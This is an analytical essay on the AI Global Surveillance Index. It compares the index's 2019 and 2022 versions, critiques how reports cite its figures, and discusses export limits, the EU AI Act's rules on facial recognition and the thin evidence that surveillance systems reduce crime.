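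Feldstein argued that whether a government uses the technology for repression depends most on the quality of its governance. He would ask whether the country has a record of human rights violations, a strong rule of law and independent institutions that can hold officials to account. He thought democracies could abuse the technology too. Baltimore's police, for example, secretly had the whole city photographed from the air, every second for up to ten hours a day, and used facial recognition to monitor and arrest protesters. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) similarly treats AI-enabled authoritarian practices as possible under any formal type of regime.

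This is a reasonable view, but the index can't be used to test it. It also has less independent support than it may appear to have. *Export of Digital Surveillance Technologies From China to Developing Countries*, a literature review, found that almost all the reports it consulted named quality of governance as the most important factor. The review's wording is very close to Feldstein's, so some of that agreement may come from his paper.

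Carter and Carter have stronger evidence, from 153 Huawei projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017, worth about $1.6 billion in total. To estimate what would have happened in each recipient country without Huawei technology, they used data from countries that had not received it. In autocracies, the projects led to more digital surveillance, internet shutdowns, online filtering and repression of people for what they posted, but Carter and Carter found none of these effects in democracies. Market size, demand for cheap telecommunications and earlier Chinese aid mattered more than regime type, which did not appear to determine who got the technology.

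Regime type can therefore be a good predictor of which governments will abuse surveillance technology even when it is a poor predictor of which ones have it. The projects in that study include general telecommunications equipment, so the size of the effects may not carry over to facial recognition or safe cities. Carter and Carter's explanation for the difference probably still applies, because courts, legislatures, independent media and civil society can restrain how governments use camera networks as well as phone networks.

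## Choosing a version and citing it in policy debate

The supplier and regime figures above come from the 2019 index. Feldstein (2022) gives a newer count of countries with AI surveillance, at least 97 out of 179, in *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)*.

| | 2019 index | 2022 update |
|---|---|---|
| Countries surveyed | 176 | 179 |
| Countries with an entry | 75 (43%) | 97 (54%) |
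| Safe city platforms | 56 | 64 |
| Facial recognition | 64 | 78 |
| Smart policing | 52 | 69 |
| Social media surveillance | not counted | 38 |
| Date of most sources | 2017 to 2019 | 2017 to 2022 |

### Why the extra 22 countries don't measure growth

The 2022 version of the index lists 22 more countries than the 2019 version, but this may not mean that AI surveillance spread to 22 more countries in under three years. The 2022 version also counts social media monitoring, which could have added countries by itself. A government that monitors social media but has none of the three original technologies would be listed in 2022 but not in 2019.

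At most 19 of the 97 countries can have a tick only for social media, because the other 78 have facial recognition. On the 2019 definition, the count for 2022 is therefore between 78 and 97, an increase of 3 to 22 countries. Anyone who needs the exact number can count the countries in the 2022 table, leaving out those whose only tick is for social media.

Feldstein's own writing is inconsistent about this change. In *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance*, Feldstein wrote that the 2019 index measured four technologies, including social media monitoring. The 2019 working paper lists three, and its appendix puts social media monitoring under "communications surveillance", separately from AI surveillance.

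The 2022 version also added "big data" to the title. The dataset's description doesn't define the term, which could cover police databases that involve little or no AI. Smart policing, the category where this would matter most, grew by a third, compared with 22 percent for facial recognition and 14 percent for safe cities. The description also limits the index to public surveillance by state authorities and excludes hospitals and personal devices. If those exclusions changed the count, they would lower it.

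The researchers also had three more years of documents. If a police force bought a system in 2017 and the public learned of it in 2020, its country could be missing from the 2019 index and present in the update, even though it had acquired nothing new. The description mentions no procedure for removing systems that governments have since switched off. It says both that the 97 governments "have acquired" these capabilities and that they are "actively using" them, but acquisition is much easier to show from public documents.

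AI surveillance probably did spread between 2019 and 2022. The two totals just can't show how quickly.

Comparing political systems across the versions is no safer, because Feldstein classified countries by his average of three ratings in 2019 and by V-Dem's own classes in 2022. The share counted as democracies fell from 60 percent (45 of 75 countries) to 54 percent (52 of 97). India, Ivory Coast, Malaysia, the Philippines, Serbia and Singapore are all electoral democracies in the 2019 table and electoral autocracies in his 2022 paper. Some of them may have become less democratic in the meantime, but Singapore's politics had hardly changed.

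### Which version to use

The 2022 update is the better source for how many countries have AI surveillance and whether a particular country does. It also describes its company column more accurately, as a list of "frequently mentioned" companies. The 2019 index is still the source to cite for the published figures on suppliers, regime types and military spending, which should be given with the year.

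A careful writer citing the headline figure would say that public sources documented AI or big data surveillance by state authorities in at least 97 of 179 countries as of March 2022, when Feldstein last updated the data. The writer would also give the version number, because the current dataset is version 4 but Feldstein cites version 3 in his 2022 paper.

Version 4 seems to be the latest, as it was in February 2026. At that time the index's own web page, Carnegie Endowment's *AI Global Surveillance Technology*, still presented the 176-country version from 2019. This is probably why people still cite the older count.

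A more recent set of Carnegie figures measures digital repression rather than AI surveillance, so it doesn't update the index. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Feldstein and Joshi, 2026) reported that 91 countries scored above the mean level of digital repression in 2025, up from 86 in 2021. A reader who compared the 91 with the index's 2022 figure of 97 might mistake the difference for a decline in AI surveillance.

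The repression scores cover surveillance, censorship, internet shutdowns and disinformation, with or without AI. *Digital Repression Index (updated 2021 data)* (Feldstein, 2022) describes the 2021 edition as a "latent construct". It combines several indicators into one estimate, including how far a government monitors, censors and shuts down social media, and whether it or the political parties spread false information. A government can therefore score highly without using AI, for example by cutting off the internet.

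The same country can look very different on the two measures. The Czech Republic has an entry in the 2019 index, but its 2021 repression score was −1.10, among the lowest of the 67 countries in Feldstein's table. Gabon scored 0.76 but had no entry in the 2019 index.

The number of countries above the mean is also a poor measure of change. If Feldstein and Joshi recalculated the mean each year, that number depends on how the scores are distributed, and could rise even if repression fell everywhere. The mean itself is more informative. It rose from 0.12 to 0.16, a small change given that those 67 countries alone ranged from −1.25 to 1.09. Feldstein and Joshi think AI is "undoubtedly" a big factor in the rise, and they may be right, but the score doesn't separate AI from other methods, so it can't show how much AI contributed.

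### Two recent citations

The World Bank's 2026 World Development Report, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, cites the index for the claim that at least 75 countries were using AI surveillance as of 2019. The number is right, and giving the year keeps readers from mistaking it for a current count. But the report should have used the newer count of 97, which had been available for four years.

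The World Bank adds that 75 is likely a lower bound, because recent AI models perform better. The conclusion is sound, but mainly for other reasons. The count was too low for 2019 because the search missed countries, and it is too low for 2026 because governments have bought more systems since. Better models mainly change how much capability a tick in the table represents. Feldstein's working paper cites American government tests in which the failure rate of facial recognition searches fell from 4 percent to 0.2 percent between 2014 and 2018. A country that upgraded its software in those years would have become much better at identifying people, but its row in the table would look the same.

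The World Bank also cites the index for the claim that adoption was increasing in all regions. The index can't show this because it covers only one point in time. Feldstein wrote that global adoption was rising rapidly and, two sentences later, that the countries came from all regions. The World Bank seems to have merged the two statements.

A chart published on the charting service Datawrapper in October 2026 contains a more serious error. It shows 95 percent of liberal democracies using facial recognition. In the index's 2019 data, only 20 of the 39 liberal democracies had an entry for any technology, so at most 51 percent could have had one for facial recognition.

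The chart's figure of 95 percent fits 21 of the 22 liberal democracies in the 2022 update, which means the calculation leaves out every liberal democracy without an entry. V-Dem counted 34 liberal democracies in 2021, and 21 of 34 is 62 percent. It would be accurate to say that 95 percent of the liberal democracies with documented AI surveillance have facial recognition. The equivalent figure for the other 75 countries in the update is 76 percent, so the difference is real but much smaller than it appears in the chart.

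The same mistake can affect any percentage taken from the index, because the detailed table lists only countries with an entry. Anyone who calculates a share from that table will get a share of the countries with AI surveillance unless they add the missing countries.

### Swing states and export limits

Feldstein's main policy argument in 2022 was that "swing states" deserved more attention than either China or the established democracies. He used the term for weak democracies and regimes that mix democratic and autocratic features. He listed 67 of them, and 44 had AI surveillance. His reason was that their courts and legislatures are often too weak to prevent abuse, but campaigners still have room to object. In Belgrade, for example, the SHARE Foundation put stickers on the poles of Huawei's cameras, with codes that linked to its website.

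The index supports the first step of this argument, because swing states had a higher rate of AI surveillance (66 percent) than the remaining countries (47 percent). The comparison is a little loose, because Feldstein chose the 67 swing states partly by V-Dem's electoral democracy score and partly by his own judgement. Their scores range from 0.81 out of 1 (Jamaica and the Czech Republic) to 0.34 (Serbia). They consist of 36 electoral democracies, 29 electoral autocracies and two countries, Israel and Botswana, that V-Dem classed as liberal democracies.

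The next step in the argument is that these governments are likely to abuse their surveillance technology. Feldstein based this on his earlier research, which found a strong relationship between restrictions on political liberties and later abuse of such technology. He also gave examples, such as Indian police using facial recognition in sweeps of poor neighbourhoods with many Muslims and migrants. He conceded that in many swing states there was little information about how governments used their systems, and that in some of them no pattern of abuse had emerged.

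Calls for export limits have also drawn on the index. In 2019 Feldstein complained that democracies were doing too little to control the spread of AI surveillance tools. By 2022 the United States required licences for some sensitive exports and restricted dealings with particular Chinese companies, partly because of abuses in Xinjiang. The UN human rights office had gone further and recommended a moratorium on the sale and use of AI systems that seriously threaten human rights until safeguards existed. In 2026 the World Bank still describes a lack of international norms on exporting surveillance technology.

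The index is most useful in this debate as evidence that American companies also supply this technology, which it found in 32 countries. Controls aimed only at China would not cover that trade. But an official deciding whether to license a sale needs to know which agency is buying, what the product does and how the buyer has behaved before, and the table includes none of this.

The index is even less useful for judging bans on facial recognition. Hundreds of American cities could follow Portland, Oregon, in banning the technology without changing the United States' row, as long as one city still used it.

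### Surveillance as an existential risk factor

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) use Feldstein's findings more ambitiously. They follow the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, and a risk factor as something that makes such a catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one.

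They argue that AI surveillance is spreading faster than the laws and ethical rules meant to govern it, and that even stable democracies fail to protect people's rights. A repressive autocracy could use such surveillance to make itself permanent. Under Ord's definition, that regime could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died, because humanity would never regain its freedom to do anything better.

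Feldstein's paper gives them evidence that AI surveillance exists in every region and under every type of government. They also quote his claim that it was spreading faster than experts had realised, but that claim has much weaker support because it rests on the flawed comparison with Freedom House. They misquote him slightly as well, leaving out "adequately" where he wrote that democracies frequently fail to "adequately protect" individual rights. They take him to mean that democracies break their own rules, but he was discussing international human rights standards.

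These slips don't invalidate the argument, because Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen claim only that surveillance makes a permanent autocracy more possible, whatever its actual probability, which takes little evidence to support. Showing that the risk is large would require evidence that surveillance keeps governments in power for generations, and that such a regime could spread across the world or outlast its rivals. A count of countries with cameras has very little bearing on either.

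### Three legal tests the index cannot apply

Whether a particular system is lawful is a separate matter from whether it exists. Feldstein drew three tests from international human rights law:

- Domestic law must allow the surveillance. The law has to be public, and precise enough for people to know how to behave under it.
- The surveillance must be necessary and proportionate, so a government can't watch a whole city to solve a problem that a narrower measure would solve.
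- The aim must be legitimate. National security can qualify, but protecting a ruling party cannot. The UN human rights office also expects independent oversight, with courts that authorise surveillance and provide remedies for abuse.

Applying these tests requires knowing the text of the law, the purpose of the system, the people it targets and the alternatives the government considered. The index's yes-or-no entries include none of this information. Feldstein had trouble applying the tests even to systems he could describe in detail. He wrote about towers on the US-Mexico border that could spot people 7.5 miles away, but found it unclear how far American law covered them, let alone whether they were proportionate.

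A government can also change a system's purpose after buying it. Israel developed phone tracking to fight terrorism, then used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to trace people who might have caught the virus, which led to legal challenges. A record that Israel had the technology would be the same for both uses, but the second use needed its own justification.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* gives an idea of how much work a proper assessment takes. It follows six systems, including live facial recognition vans in Britain and licence-plate readers in the United States, through ten stages from the original idea to oversight and safeguards. It finds, for instance, that human oversight can exist on paper but fail in practice because the people using a system don't follow the rules. But the researchers chose systems with plenty of public documentation, and doing the same for 97 countries would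 be very hard.

### Where the EU's limits stand

The European Union's AI Act writes a version of these tests into law for live facial recognition. As Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains, the Act bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, with three narrow exceptions. Roughly, police may use it to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent imminent threats to life or terrorist attacks, and to find suspects in serious crimes.

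Police who rely on an exception to the ban must first assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database and get authorisation from a court or an independent authority, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*. In urgent cases they can register the system afterwards. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives mobile police cameras that look for wanted people in a shopping mall as an example of what the ban covers.

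The ban has applied since early 2025. Member states can go further and prohibit live use by police altogether, as EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* points out. In May 2022, when the law was still a proposal, Feldstein predicted, largely correctly, that requirements such as court authorisation were more likely than a complete prohibition.

The rules are different for searches of recorded footage. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 28* explains that the ban doesn't cover identification after a significant delay, which generally means that the person has probably left the scene. Systems used this way are legal but count as high-risk, which brings extra duties. Most of the police searches of photo databases that Greens/EFA found in 11 EU countries would probably fall into this category.

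Those duties have not started. They were due on 2 August 2026, but an amendment this summer moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* lists biometrics, law enforcement and border management among the uses affected. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A police force could therefore run an existing retrospective system for almost four more years before the Act's high-risk rules apply, though other laws, such as data protection law, would still apply. The amendment also added bans, but they concern sexual deepfakes and child abuse material.

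The ban on live identification does not work as an export control either, because it restricts the use of the systems but still lets companies develop and sell them.

The index is hard to use in European debates because it puts live and retrospective facial recognition in the same column. A tick for France or Germany doesn't show whether the EU AI Act bans the system, will regulate it from 2027 or allows it under an exception.

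### Do the systems work?

Governments usually justify these purchases as a way to reduce crime, but there is little evidence on whether the purchases do so. Feldstein's best-known example is Lahore, where the Pakistani government installed 8,000 cameras in 2016. Total crime in Punjab, the surrounding province, rose or stayed flat over the next several years.

This is a reason to doubt the promises, but it doesn't show that the cameras failed. Lahore has only about a tenth of Punjab's population. If it also had a tenth of the crime, a 20 percent fall in the city would lower the provincial total by 2 percent, which an increase elsewhere could easily hide. Cameras can also lead police to record more offences. A useful study would compare Lahore with similar cities that had no cameras, or compare districts that got cameras early with districts that got them late.

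The evidence that AI surveillance works is no better. Huawei wrote that its 1,800 surveillance cameras in Nairobi had significantly raised police efficiency and the detention rate, but it was selling the system. A higher detention rate doesn't necessarily mean less crime, and in some countries it would be worrying. People whom Feldstein consulted in the Philippines described the government's Chinese surveillance technology as largely "security theater", with no real effect on public safety. Other projects barely get started, such as a smart city in Kenya that Feldstein says had made almost no progress in thirteen years.

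The evidence that surveillance helps governments control their opponents is somewhat better. Carter and Carter, for example, found that Huawei projects increased digital repression in autocracies. The World Bank goes further and states that surveillance technology, once in place, suppresses later unrest. It is more cautious about whether people in poorer countries censor themselves because they know the state is watching, and calls for more research. Feldstein quotes Greitens's judgement that rigorous evidence on the effects of Chinese surveillance platforms outside China was "thin to nonexistent", which still seems about right for crime.
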